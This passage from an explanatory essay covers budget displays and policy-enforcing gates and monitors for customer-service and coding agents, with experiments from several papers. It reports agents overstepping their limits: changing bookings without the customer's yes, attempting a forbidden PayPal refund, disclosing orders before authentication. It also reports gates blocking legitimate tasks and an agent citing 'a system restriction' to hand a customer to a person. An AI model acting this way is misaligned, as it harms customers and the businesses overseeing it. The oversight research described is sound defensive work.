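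Pushing readings to the model also has a limit, because the harness can add one only between the model's outputs. The model therefore receives nothing new during a long stretch of reasoning. Fable 5.1 reasoned for ten minutes before it first checked the clock. The harness could not have sent it an updated reading during that time, and could have helped only by cutting the reasoning short.

Pulling makes more sense for facts the agent needs only for occasional actions. The refund agent does not need the delivery date in every message, so the shop can put it in the result of the order lookup, which the agent has to run anyway. A limit on message length also suits a pulled reading, because there is nothing to count until the agent has a draft. The shop could supply a tool that takes the draft and returns "212 words, 12 over the limit". A pushed reading is safer for money and time, which run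 down whatever the agent is doing.

### Raw figures or the remainder

A display can give the model a calculated figure or only the numbers needed to calculate it. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. A model worked through a set of questions, such as 500 requests to describe something a real user had asked about, and decided each time whether to pay for a web search. Every prompt gave the total budget of $10,000, the price of a search, and the number of searches so far. Half the prompts also stated how many searches remained, while the rest left the model to work it out. For example, if a search costs $50 and the model has made 60, it has $7,000 left, enough for 140 more.

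No model kept its searches under control when it had to work out how many it had left. When the prompt showed that number, most models searched less as the price rose, but they still went over budget. Qwen3-30B-A3B came closest to staying within it, while Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral Small 3.1 hardly reacted to the price. With this prompt, a model could go over budget only by requesting a search after the prompt showed that none were left, so having to do the calculation was only part of the problem. These are fairly small open-weight models, and stronger ones may need the help less.

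Cheng and colleagues' experiment on stale information gave a less favourable result, since stating the elapsed time did little for models that already had timestamps. This may be because a count of remaining searches almost determines whether another search is allowed, whereas a model that knows three minutes have passed still has to judge whether a restaurant's waiting time has changed. If so, the harness should do as much of the calculation needed to apply the rule as it can, for example by stating "Delivered 41 days ago, 11 days past the limit" instead of giving two dates.

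Raw figures are useful because a remainder alone hides mistakes. If the refund agent receives only "$0.45 left", neither the agent nor a person reading the log can tell whether the harness counted the last lookup. "Spent $1.55 of $2.00, $0.45 left" takes a few more tokens but makes an error easier to find. The Budget Tracker also shows both what the agent has used and what remains.

Even when an agent knows exactly how much of its budget is left, it still has to estimate how much the rest of the task will use. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can do this. They recorded an agent doing a task with no budget limit, then replayed the record to the same model one turn at a time. At each turn, they told the model how much it had used so far and asked for a lower and upper estimate of what it still needed. The model could also answer that it would not be able to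 finish. They tested five leading models on box-pushing puzzles, search questions, software repair and a simulated warehouse.

Models that were good at the tasks were not reliably good at estimating the tasks' cost. The correlation between the two was about 0.35, so differences in task success account for only about an eighth of the differences in estimation. This figure is a rough guide because it comes from at most 20 combinations of model and task. The paper is also inconsistent about what it correlates with task success, giving the accuracy of the cost ranges in one place and predictions of whether the task could succeed in another. On the search questions, Claude Opus 4.7 had the most correct answers (75.8%), but its ranges contained the true cost only 23.1% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 71.1% correctly, and its ranges contained the true cost 36.5% of the time.

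In every combination of model and task, the model also underestimated the remaining cost more often than it overestimated it. An agent that has an accurate reading of $0.45 may therefore start a sequence of calls that will cost $0.60.

The harness can also supply a forecast. The simplest forecast multiplies the average cost per turn so far by the number of turns left. In the warehouse, where every run lasted 12 turns, this method often predicted total cost about as well as the models did, although the models were usually better at predicting how much storage space they would use. A refund case has no fixed number of turns, but the shop could use its records of earlier cases to add a line such as "cases at this stage usually need another $0.20 to $0.60". The agent could then compare that range with the $0.45.

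### A number or an advised action

A reading can include advice on how to act as well as facts, and the Budget Tracker's instructions include both. They recommend three to five varied searches at once when at least 70% of the budget is left, and a single focused search when between 10% and 30% is left. Below 10%, they recommend avoiding whichever tool's budget is nearly used up.

Liu, Wang and colleagues always gave the numbers and the advice together, so their results don't show how much each contributed. The customer-service results suggest that the advice, or simply the added encouragement, accounted for some of the improvement. Agents without the tracker got identical results with limits of 30 and 50 calls, so the limit of 50 was evidently not constraining them. Adding the tracker still raised the success rate at that limit from 59.0% to 63.2%. Knowing how many calls remained cannot have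 produced this gain by saving agents from being cut off, though it may have encouraged them to check more before replying.

Older agents often ignored budget figures. In early 2025, *SyncMind* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on code that had stopped working because a colleague had changed part of it without their knowledge. An agent could explore the code, propose a repair or ask a simulated colleague for help, and each action used up some of a notional budget. Tripling the budget from $1,000 to $3,000 raised the share of turns in which agents asked for help by at most about one percentage point, and changed their success rate by less than two points. Halving or doubling the price of help had similarly small effects. The agents asked for help in fewer than 5% of turns to begin with, so changing its price could have little effect. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude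 3.5 Sonnet, are long out of date, and GPT-5 nano's response to its spending display shows that later models can react strongly to such figures.

With advice, the model doesn't have to work out what a number implies, but the advice's writer has to know the right action in advance. A cue such as "Deadline approaching", shown regardless of the time left, can hurry an agent that has plenty of time. Advice is safest when it appears only past a threshold where the same action is nearly always right. For example, when the refund agent has $0.10 left and a lookup costs $0.15, it should hand the case to a person.

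Acting on such a threshold can end runs that would have succeeded. Lin, Wang and colleagues calculated the effect of ending a run as soon as the model predicted that it could not finish. This would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, but it would also have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. In the shop, the equivalent loss would be customers who had to wait for a person even though the agent could have completed their refunds.

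### At every step or only near the limit

A warning that appears only near the limit takes up little context and stands out. But it cannot help an agent that gives up too early. The web-search agents that used 14 of their 100 searches would never have triggered a warning set for the last ten. Showing an agent how much it has left at every step also lets it plan, for example by starting with a broad search because it has several more left.

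Liu, Wang and colleagues and Liu, Tian and colleagues both showed the agent its budget after every call, so we can't tell from their experiments how a late warning would have compared. Lin, Wang and colleagues found that in runs that were going to fail, the models still put their chance of success above 70% after using 60% of the budget, and recognised the failure only in the last fifth. An agent that first considers its budget at that point may have too little left to do anything useful, which is a reason not to leave the warning too late.

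The right moment for a warning depends on how long the agent needs to respond. Suppose handing a refund case to a person takes one minute and a step can take up to 90 seconds. The agent may receive the warning just after committing to a step, so it needs at least two and a half minutes' notice before the ten-minute limit. In that case, a warning with one minute left would be accurate but too late. The shop can put a few plain figures in every message and add advice only when less than two and a half minutes remain.

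### When the harness shortens the context

BATS keeps its running totals in ordinary program variables, so compaction doesn't change them. The program adds one to a total after each call and inserts the current totals into the context before the model's next output. To compact the context, it deletes every tool result except the latest and occasionally replaces old reasoning with a summary.

Deleting the old tool results did no measurable harm. BATS answered 24.6% of the web questions correctly, compared with 24.3% for a version that kept them all, and it reused less than half as many stored tokens. A web agent can write the useful part of a page into its notes before the page is deleted. Deletion may be less safe when a rule depends on an exact detail, such as a delivery date, so the harness should keep such details in its own records and put them back into the agent's context.

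The agent also needs to see the limit itself. After compaction, "$0.45 left" means little if the summary has dropped the rule about what to do when the money runs out. Putting the limit and its consequence beside the figure takes about a dozen words.

A summary can also keep a reading after it is out of date. If the model writes "four minutes left" into its summary, the phrase will still be there three minutes later, next to a new reading that contradicts it. The harness can prevent this by removing old readings before the model writes a summary and timestamping each new one.

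### What carries over from the cockpit

Hutchins's view that a speed bug changes the pilot's task resembles the cognitive scientist Donald Norman's account of "cognitive artifacts", objects that help people think. Zhou and colleagues build their review of agents on this idea. In their summary of Norman, a shopping list replaces the difficult task of recalling the items with the easier one of recognising them, rather than enlarging the shopper's memory. They argue that a good harness likewise turns a problem into a form that the model can already solve reliably.

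The four properties that recurred in cockpits and operating rooms suggest how to do this for a reading:

1. **The marker sits where someone decides to act.** The Budget Tracker's figures come straight after the latest tool result, so they are among the last things in the context when the model chooses its next call. A running total at the top of the conversation would be further from the decision, and it would have to change there every time. For the 30-day rule, the equivalent place is the result of the order lookup that comes just before a refund.
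2. **Comparison replaces recall.** The reading should show the current value next to the limit, in the same units. A program can go a step further than the bug and state the outcome, such as "outside the refund window", so that the model does not have to compare anything.
3. **Two people hold the value independently.** A model that repeats the harness's figure in its own notes adds no protection. The shop could instead compare the harness's total with the bills from the companies that run its tools, and investigate when they differ.
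4. **One wrong input spreads to every copy.** If the harness forgets to count calls that fail and run again, every message will understate the spending in the same way, and the consistency will make the figure look trustworthy. Naming the source, as in "courier's record, read at 14:02", gives an agent or a person some way to question it.

The comparison with pilots is imperfect. A pilot watching the runway may notice from the corner of an eye that the needle has moved towards a bug, but a model has no equivalent of peripheral vision. Nothing in its context changes while it is producing an output, and it cannot use a figure that the harness has not put there. Even a reading that is in the context may have no effect, as with the timestamps in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. Moving a light or a dial a few inches can determine whether a pilot notices it, but for a model, a designer can change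 only the text, its position or its timing.

The other difference is that a reading uses up context, while a bug can stay on the dial without using up anything. Zhou and colleagues point out that the parts of a harness compete for this limited space. Suppose that a reading takes 30 tokens and the harness adds one after each of 40 calls. By the end, the readings occupy 1,200 tokens, and all but the latest are out of date. Since the model receives the whole conversation again for every output, it processes 24,600 tokens of readings in total. Deleting each reading when the next arrives would reduce the total processed to 1,200, although changing earlier text can prevent the harness from reusing stored work on the tokens that follow it.

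A reading may still save more tokens than it uses. In Liu, Tian and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4.1 mini used 44% fewer tokens when it had prices and running totals than when it had neither, and GPT-5 nano used 24% fewer, because the agents made fewer wasteful calls. BATS, a more elaborate aid that the same researchers tested, used four to six times as many tokens as the agents without cost information. With GPT-5 nano, BATS solved 52.8% of tasks within budget, compared with 48.5% for the simple display of prices and totals, and part of that advantage came from a program that blocked overspending.

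### Whether training will make displays unnecessary

Someone could reasonably object that all this is temporary, since shops will not have to design displays for models if developers train those models to keep track of time and money. Ma and colleagues argue similarly that awareness of time should be built into the model rather than supplied by extra software.

They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, in two stages. The first used a large set of worked examples, including a million in which a bigger model solved problems with access to the timer. The second was reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and a score determines which behaviour it learns. Late answers scored zero, on-time answers got a small fixed score, and correct on-time answers got more, with a bonus that grew with the share of the allotted time used. The table shows how many questions each version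 finished in three quarters of the usual time.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | AIME (competition maths) | GPQA (graduate-level science) | MATH (mixed maths problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.0% | 36.0% | 48.0% |
| After the worked examples | 46.7% | 48.0% | 56.0% |
| After the examples and ordinary reinforcement learning | 33.3% | 46.0% | 48.0% |
| After the examples and reinforcement learning with time limits | 53.3% | 52.0% | 56.0% |

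Training helped, mostly through the worked examples, but even the best version was late on nearly half the questions. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers regardless of time, undid much of the improvement. So if training ignores a time limit, a model can get worse at keeping to it while getting better at the task.

The original model called its timer on 53% to 94% of the questions, depending on the question set, and the trained model called it on every question in all three sets. In one example from Ma and colleagues, the trained model has 5.31 seconds to find the height of a cylinder. It calls the timer, gets a reading of 0.54 seconds, calculates that it has about 4.77 left, solves the problem and calls the timer again. Training had taught it to check the timer and subtract the reading from its time limit. Ma and colleagues' comparisons do not include the trained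 model without the timer, so they do not show how well it would manage alone.

A model that isn't shown how much time has passed would probably judge it badly, because the time an answer takes depends on the speed of the computer and the tools as well as on what the model writes. During training, Ma and colleagues multiplied the model's reported thinking time by varying amounts to imitate faster and slower machines, so a fixed sense of how long a sentence takes would have misled it. The Knowledge of Preconditions theorem implies that training cannot replace information the model lacks.

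Training changes what a display has to contain. A model that subtracts reliably doesn't need the computed remainder, and one that plans well doesn't need the advice. Agents may need displayed forecasts for longer. Lin, Wang and colleagues trained another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to estimate its remaining costs, and gave it its spending so far throughout. Its accuracy in predicting whether it could finish rose from 25.5% to about 90%, but its cost ranges contained the true figure at most 47% of the time. If a second agent draws on the same $2 for a case, the first agent will also need to be shown the spending so far, however well its developer has trained it.

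## Having a program check the rule before the action

A display leaves the decision to the model, which may still get it wrong, as GPT-4.1 mini did when it overspent despite seeing its running total. Models also break rules that need no instrument. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, studied agents that change airline bookings and shop orders and must get the customer's explicit "yes" first. The agents had everything the customer had written, but their most common violation was making changes without that yes. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe a customer who wants a credit card purchase refunded to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had instructions to refund only to the original payment method or a gift card, but it tried to pay the PayPal account.

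A shop has good reason to have a program check a rule, instead of the model, when the program can read the condition and a mistake is hard to undo. The program applies the same test every time, however the customer words the request. A program is a poor choice for a rule such as "do not pressure the customer", which takes judgement to apply.

### From removing a tool to checking afterwards

The strongest option is to remove the tool. An agent without a refund tool cannot issue a late refund, even if nobody knows the delivery date. However, it can't issue any other refunds either. Yu and colleagues measured this kind of drawback on simulated banking tasks, using a filter that picks a few tools for each task and withholds the rest. The agent's success rate fell from 79.2% to 58.3% because the filter also withheld tools that the tasks needed.

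A shop can instead keep the tool and limit what the agent can enter. The PayPal refund is possible only because the refund tool lets the agent name any payment method. If the tool accepted only an order number and a choice between "original method" and "gift card", and ordinary code filled in the account details, the agent could not request the forbidden refund. This works well for rules about the form of an action, but it does not help with the 30-day rule, because late and on-time refund requests differ only in the order number.

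To enforce the 30-day rule, the shop needs a program that can read the delivery date and check it before each refund. If a rule's condition depends on what was said in the conversation and no program can recognise it reliably, a second model can judge each call instead, although it will also make mistakes. Checking after the action is the weakest option because it cannot prevent a late refund. It may be enough for actions that are easy to reverse, and it lets the shop measure how often the earlier checks fail.

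A tool that lets an agent follow one rule can also let it break another. Suppose the shop gives its agent an order lookup so that it can learn delivery dates. The agent can then also reveal one customer's order to another, so the shop needs a rule about checking identity. In one of Kamath and colleagues' tests, a customer called Sofia Li asked to return a camera, and the agent fetched and disclosed the order details before confirming who she was. A second model supervising the agent did not prevent this.

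### What a gate can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out in 2000 which rules a program can enforce by watching another program and stopping it. Such a monitor sees each step just before it happens. It knows the steps so far, but not what the program will do later or what it would have done in other circumstances. A rule therefore has to meet three requirements:

1. One can tell whether a run obeys the rule by looking at that run alone.
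2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
3. Every violation shows after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call such rules safety properties. Schneider's simplest example forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in one where it allows everything and moves to the other when the program reads a file. From then on, it stops the program if the program tries to send a message.

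A monitor that checks each action beforehand cannot guarantee that every customer who pays for a service will receive it. However long the customer has waited, the seller might still deliver, so the rule is never definitely broken. Stopping the seller would not help, because the seller could then not deliver. After the customer pays, the monitor can at most block every action by the seller except delivery.

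Similarly, a gate can make the refund agent follow "refund only after the customer confirms", but not "refund every customer who is entitled to it". Gates can therefore prevent forbidden actions but not over-refusal. A gate also can't enforce a rule that the agent must treat similar customers alike, because nobody can check that rule by looking at one conversation.

Time limits are hard to enforce, even though a violation happens at a definite moment. Schneider considers a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a set number of seconds. A monitor can't enforce this rule, because stopping the program doesn't stop the clock. It can enforce a limit counted in program steps, because a stopped program takes no more steps. Similarly, a gate can limit the refund agent to 20 tool calls, but it can't make the agent finish a case within ten minutes.

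Schneider also warns that the monitor must cover every way to take the action. A program may have many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden, and the monitor can enforce the rule about files only if it detects them all. If the shop's agent can also hand out store credit, a check on the refund tool alone won't cover that credit.

### Gates that can hold back or add actions

Agent gates usually return an error rather than stop the whole run, so that the agent can try something else. Schneider points out that this does not enlarge the set of enforceable rules. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker show that a monitor can enforce more rules if it can also suppress individual actions and insert others. They call these monitors edit automata.

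One of their examples is a rule that any run in which the program does something must eventually include an audit. A monitor that can only stop the program cannot enforce this, because a run that has no audit yet may still get one. An edit automaton holds back the program's actions, lets the program continue as if they had happened, and releases them all when the audit arrives. If the audit never arrives, none of the actions take effect, so the rule is kept. A shop that requires a note in the case file for each refund could use the same method. The gate would hold the refund until the agent writes the note, or write a standard note itself.

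The method works only for actions that can be delayed. As Ligatti and colleagues point out, a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide that the program should not have sent it. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) therefore sorts actions by what a monitor can do about them. The table adds examples from the refund agent.

| What the monitor can do | Khoury and Hallé's example | Refund agent |
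|---|---|---|
| Insert or suppress the action | Opening a file | Writing a standard note in the case file |
| Insert it but not suppress it | A delay before handling a request | A pause before another attempt |
| Suppress it but not insert it | Sending an email | Asking the customer a question in the agent's own words |
| Only observe it | None given | The refund window closing |

A monitor can also do harm by interfering. Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu (2021), in *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers*, applied edit automata to the small computers that run industrial equipment such as pumps. They require a monitor to prevent incorrect behaviour, leave correct behaviour unchanged, and never bring the system to a standstill. Gates for agents can easily fail the last requirement.

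### From a written policy to a gate

Yu and colleagues built NOMOS, which turns a company's written policy into a gate. A language model reads the policy once and proposes rules, ordinary programs check and repair them, and the gate then applies them without calling a model. Each rule has an identifier, a type, a list of the tools it guards, a condition that a program can evaluate, and the policy sentence it came from. For example, the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a rule that blocks the tool for changing flights when the booking is in basic economy.

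The gate checks conditions against a store of facts, which it fills only from the fields of tool results and the customer's messages. Nothing the agent writes enters the store, so the agent cannot unlock a change by saying that the customer has agreed.

The gate also accepts each confirmation only once. In one conversation, a customer confirmed a booking, but the booking tool rejected the call because of a formatting error. The agent tried again without asking, and the gate blocked it because the first attempt had used up the confirmation. The agent could have solved this by asking the customer again, but it apologised for "a system restriction" and transferred the customer to a person.

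A rule's type determines what happens when a fact is missing. A "forbidden" rule blocks a call while its condition is true, and a "precondition" rule blocks a call until its condition is true. If the gate always had the delivery date, the shop could write the 30-day rule either way, forbidding refunds when the window is closed or requiring the window to be open. Without the date, the gate can't establish either condition, so the forbidden rule lets the refund through even if the window has closed, and the precondition blocks it even if the window is still open. Yu and colleagues prefer preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorisation.

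Many of the rules the model proposed would not have worked. The retail policy tells the agent to authenticate each customer at the start of the conversation. In 4 of the 53 proposed retail rules, the model turned this into a ban on using any tool before authentication, including the two lookups that authenticate customers by email or by name and postcode. Under such a rule, the agent could never have authenticated a customer or used any tool. NOMOS prevents this with a table of the tools that can make each condition true, and it removes those tools from the list of tools that the rule restricts. It also repairs other faults, such as a proposed rule that required the customer's confirmation before the agent could look up a flight.

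When Yu and colleagues turned off all these repairs in a separate trial, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. The check for standstills examines one rule at a time, so it misses pairs of rules in which each rule blocks the tool the other needs.

A rule can also run without errors and still be wrong. Under a telephone company's policy, the agent had to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The proposed rule banned payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is when the company wants them sent. Yu and colleagues caught the mistake by testing the rule on recorded conversations from an agent without a gate. It would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully. Any company with logs can run the same test before it turns on a gate.

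### Fewer violations and fewer actions

Yu and colleagues tested the gate on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, with a small open-weight model, gemma-4-26B, as the agent. They ran 250 airline and 456 retail conversations with the gate and the same number without it. In the table, a "change" is a tool call that alters a booking, an order or a customer's details. The researchers counted violations using a separate set of rules they had written by hand, to avoid judging the gate by its own rules.

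| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes made | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Changes that broke a rule | 234 | 3 | 188 | 40 |
| Violation rate | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Attempts the gate refused | – | 226 | – | 208 |
| Successful conversations | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Successful conversations with no violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

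With the gate, the airline agent made a third as many changes, and most of the changes it no longer made were violations. The number of changes that obeyed the rules fell slightly, from 119 to 113. In retail, that number rose from 423 to 542.

The size of the improvement depends on how one reads the confirmation rule. Yu and colleagues require a separate yes for each change, so a customer who agrees to two changes at once has confirmed only one. If a single yes may cover everything the agent has just proposed, the gate reduces the violation rate from 36.8% to 2.6% for the airline and from 13.6% to 5.3% for retail. These reductions are much smaller than under the stricter reading, and the rise in retail conversations that succeeded with no violation almost disappears.

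Most of the remaining violations come from gaps in the gate's rules. In retail, 21 of the 40 remaining violations involved two clauses missing from the gate, on where refunds may go and on exchanging an item for itself. Another 14 broke the confirmation rule, mostly because the gate's version did not cover the tool that changes a customer's address. Schneider warned about this problem, where the monitor does not check every route to an action.

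The effect on task success is less clear. For single attempts, neither the rise for the airline nor the slight fall in retail is statistically significant. The airline gain is significant when the agent has to succeed at the same task several times. When it had to succeed three times, the rate rose from 23% to 37%.

Even that gain needs careful interpretation, because the right outcome in many airline tasks is to change nothing. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) counts 24 of the same benchmark's 50 airline tasks as requests that the agent should refuse. An agent that never changed a booking could in principle pass all 24 and score 48%. When Yu and colleagues used the same gate with a different model, Llama-3.3-70B, its success rate rose from 22.8% to 46.8%, while the number of changes it made fell from 413 to 28. With the gate, it succeeded in 117 of 250 conversations, and at least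 89 of those contained no change, so much of this model's gain must have come from leaving bookings alone.

### Legitimate work that the gate refused

Yu and colleagues ran the gate on conversations that had succeeded without it to find out how many of its refusals were mistaken. The gate would have blocked 109 calls. A stronger model, given the full policy and the conversation, classified 57 of them as permissible. In 48 of the 57, the disagreement was over whether one yes could cover several changes. The researchers checked the other nine against the records and found that the six retail refusals were correct and the three airline refusals were wrong.

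The mistaken refusals came from the rule about basic economy. The policy forbids changing the flights but allows changing the cabin, and the agent uses the same tool for both. The hand-written rules contained the same error, so they agreed with every one of the gate's airline refusals. Two sets of rules may agree only because they share a misreading.

A rule that does not suit the job can block far more of an agent's ordinary tasks. Yu and colleagues also wrote policies for four simulated office assistants. These generally let the assistant act only on people, places and files that the user had named, to protect against instructions hidden in documents. The table shows how many ordinary tasks the agent completed when the documents contained no hidden instructions.

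| Assistant | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Banking | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Email, calendar and files | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Team messaging | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The differences for travel and banking could be due to chance, but the other two are too large. In the messaging tasks, a user might ask the assistant to summarise an article that Bob posted and send the summary to the team. The assistant has to find the link by reading messages, but the rule forbids it to open links the user did not supply. The gate enforces the rule correctly, so a better sensor would not help. The company would have to change the rule or accept that the assistant cannot complete such tasks.

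Some refusals had a simpler cause. The gate looked for verbs such as "update" and "pay" to decide whether a user had asked for a change. One user of the travel assistant asked it to "add an event", and the gate refused because "add" was not on its list.

### Who evaluates the condition

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives developers a small language for writing rules. Each rule specifies an event, the conditions to check and a response. For example, before a money transfer, a rule can have the harness ask the user for approval if the recipient is not a family member. The other responses are stopping the agent, having the model re-examine its plan, and inserting an action, as an edit automaton does. The developer writes the code that evaluates each condition or has a model write it.

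In a test with a simulated household robot, the agent without the rules carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in a category. With the rules, it carried out none, but the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks they were testing, so the result shows that developers can encode known hazards but doesn't show whether the rules would catch new ones.

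Agent-C, a system by Kamath and colleagues, enforces rules about the order of actions, such as authenticating a customer before opening an order. It records every tool call and result, and it can query the company's data directly. In the PayPal case, it compares the requested payment method with the one on the order, even if the agent hasn't looked that up. A solver, a program that works out whether logical statements can all be true together, checks each call while the model is generating it. If the call would break a rule, the model has to generate another. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, compliance rose from 77.4% to 100%, and the share of tasks completed within the rules rose from 71.8% to 75.2%. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the share of tasks completed within the rules rose from 66.1% to 70.6%.

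Conditions that depend on what people said are harder for a program to check. According to Kang and colleagues, about two thirds of the airline policy's requirements are conditions like this, such as whether the agent offered insurance and the customer answered. In their system, PolicyGuard, a second model reads the whole conversation before each change, marks each requirement as met or not met, and either passes the call or blocks it with a message about what is missing.

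The second model needs the conversation because a permitted change and a forbidden one can look the same without it. When Kang and colleagues removed the conversation from a simpler version of PolicyGuard, the second model let no change through in 104 conversations that called for one.

Kang and colleagues scored each agent on how many airline tasks it got right in all four attempts. PolicyGuard raised this share from 46% to 58% for GPT-5.4, from 72% to 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 48% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nearly all of the gain came from requests that the agent should refuse. Of the 26 tasks that required a change, Sonnet passed 15 with PolicyGuard and 13 without it, and the other two models passed no more than before. A rival system that checks only the inputs of each call blocked so many legitimate changes that Sonnet passed only 5 of the 26.

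Yu and colleagues built their own version of PolicyGuard to compare with their gate. Task success did not differ significantly, but conversations with PolicyGuard took 74% longer and needed 347 extra model calls over 250 conversations. With a small local model as the judge, the agent got 16% of tasks right in all five attempts, compared with 32% with the gate.

A program may not be able to replace the second model everywhere. The airline policy requires the agent to list the details of a change before the customer says yes. Yu and colleagues wrote rules by hand that check for the yes but not the list, because they found no way for a program to check the list. A shop could let a program check for the yes and ask a second model only about the list, which would save some model calls when the yes is missing.

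*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses the weakness that Schneider identified, that a monitor cannot make an agent do something later. One of its rules requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. A gate can block the write, but it cannot make the agent read the file later. Soteria has the agent write a plan in a restricted language before it acts, and a program verifies that every path through the plan obeys the rules, including rules about later steps. If the plan fails, the agent gets the reasons and up to eight attempts to fix it. A monitor then also checks each call, since the agent may depart from its plan. When the monitor blocks a call, the plan shows the agent what to do instead.

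Claude Opus 4.6 completed 52% of airline tasks without a violation when it had no safeguard, 56% with AgentSpec and 88% with Soteria. In a trial with GPT-5.4-mini, planning and verification without the monitor still left 12 violations, and adding the monitor eliminated them. Writing the rules took a few hours for each set of tasks.

He and colleagues report that 100% of Soteria's runs obeyed the rules, but they measured this with the same rules that the monitor enforces, and they corrected some of those rules while checking the results. The 100% figure isn't directly comparable to NOMOS's violation rates of 2.6% and 6.9%, which were measured against separate rules.

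| System | What it can observe | What evaluates the condition | Cost while the agent works |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOMOS | The proposed call, tool results and the customer's messages | A program with a fixed list of conditions | Microseconds per call |
| AgentSpec | The proposed action and the agent's steps so far | Code for each condition | Milliseconds, plus any wait for the user |
| Agent-C | Calls and results so far, and the company's data | A logic solver | Solver checks, and new output after a rejected call |
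| PolicyGuard | The proposed call and the whole conversation | A second language model | One model call per proposed change |
| Soteria | The plan, and calls and results so far | A verifier before the agent acts, then a monitor | 1.7 to 6.7 times the cost of an airline task with no safeguard |

Soteria is expensive in conversations because the agent makes a new plan each time the customer replies. On long office tasks that needed only one plan, Soteria cut Opus's cost from $0.97 to $0.43 per task because the agent wasted fewer steps.

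### Hooks and linters in coding agents

Developers can add such checks to an existing harness through hooks, which are points where the harness runs a program the developer supplied. Wang and colleagues connect AgentSpec to LangChain, a common framework for building agents, at three points: before an action, after its result arrives, and when the agent finishes. Claude Code has similar hooks, including one that can block a tool call before it runs.

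A hook that runs when an agent tries to finish can enforce some rules that otherwise couldn't be enforced. For example, "run the tests at some point" can be changed to "run the tests before finishing", which the agent violates at a definite moment, when it finishes without having run them. The hook can block the agent from finishing until it has run the tests, though it can't force the agent to run them.

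Coding agents also work with linters, programs that check code for breaches of a team's conventions without running it. A linter checks the code after the agent has written it, which is early enough if nobody has used the code yet. Its role depends on how the harness runs it. If the agent has to call the linter, its report is a pulled reading. If a hook runs it after every edit, the report is a pushed reading, and if a hook blocks the agent from submitting code that fails, the linter is part of a gate. Its error messages can also include instructions for fixing the problem, as PolicyGuard's do.

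Checking code is harder when the agent can run whatever it writes. Wang and colleagues suggest detecting file deletion by searching a program for a particular delete command, but a program can delete a file in many other ways. A team that must not lose its files would do better to run the agent under an account without permission to delete them.

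## Rules whose condition cannot be read directly

The shop's rule against pressuring customers depends on a condition that no database holds, and so do other kinds of rules. A rule against harmful advice depends on what happens after the conversation ends. A rule that staff must inspect returned lamps carefully depends on how the staff did the inspection, which may leave no trace. A second model can read a conversation and give a verdict, as in PolicyGuard, but the shop has no record, such as a delivery date or account balance, to check that verdict against.

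### Six choices and what each one loses

The shop can ask someone who knows. The customer knows best whether the agent's messages felt like pressure, but may not want to complain while still waiting for a refund. Asking also takes time. In *SARC*, Besanson (2026) simulated a purchasing agent that sent about 160 of every 1,000 orders to human reviewers, which adds up to 16 hours of work at the assumed six minutes per order. Waiting times rise steeply when reviewers have little spare capacity, so an answer may arrive too late to be useful.

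A proxy, such as the number of times the agent repeats a declined offer, avoids the wait. A gate could block the third attempt. The shop then mishandles every case in which the count doesn't reflect the pressure on the customer. The count misses a single forceful message, and it goes up when a customer who declined an offer later asks to hear it again.

Alternatively, the shop can replace the rule with one whose condition can be read directly, such as "offer store credit at most once per case". Anyone with the log can then tell whether the agent complied. But the shop has given up its original standard, so an agent that bullies a customer without mentioning store credit would still comply.

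Refusing by default protects against the worst outcome. In Besanson's simulation, an order from a new supplier waits for a review, and the gate rejects it if nobody responds. About 135 of every 1,000 orders came from new suppliers, so a company with no reviewers would reject all of them, even those from sound suppliers. Refusing by default is also a poor choice when not acting can do as much harm as acting.

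If the shop's staff review conversations afterwards, they can consider tone, context and any later complaint. This may be the only way to detect harm that appears later. The review comes too late to protect the customer, so it suits mistakes that the shop can correct. When Besanson's simulated company checked its rules only afterwards, 26.8 orders per 1,000 went through without the approval they needed.

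Finally, the shop can keep "do not pressure the customer" as guidance but stop relying on it. The instruction may still improve the agent's manner, but the shop no longer has a basis for assuring customers that the instruction prevents pressure. It therefore has to limit the harm in another way, for example by letting customers change their minds about store credit within a week.

### Complete records of incomplete checks

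Before an operation, surgical teams pause to go through a checklist of items such as the patient's identity, the procedure and the equipment. A hospital manager cannot observe every pause, so the completed form serves as a proxy for the check. *When a checklist is not enough*, by Raman, Leveson and colleagues, cites research in which the records showed 100% compliance, but observers in the operating room found that teams completed the checklist less than 10% of the time.

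Other studies found smaller gaps. *Checklist Design Reconsidered* describes one in which teams ticked 85% of the items but did only 54% of the tasks. In another, observers watched operations in which staff ticked every box, but the teams did the matching task between 0% and 97% of the time, depending on the item.

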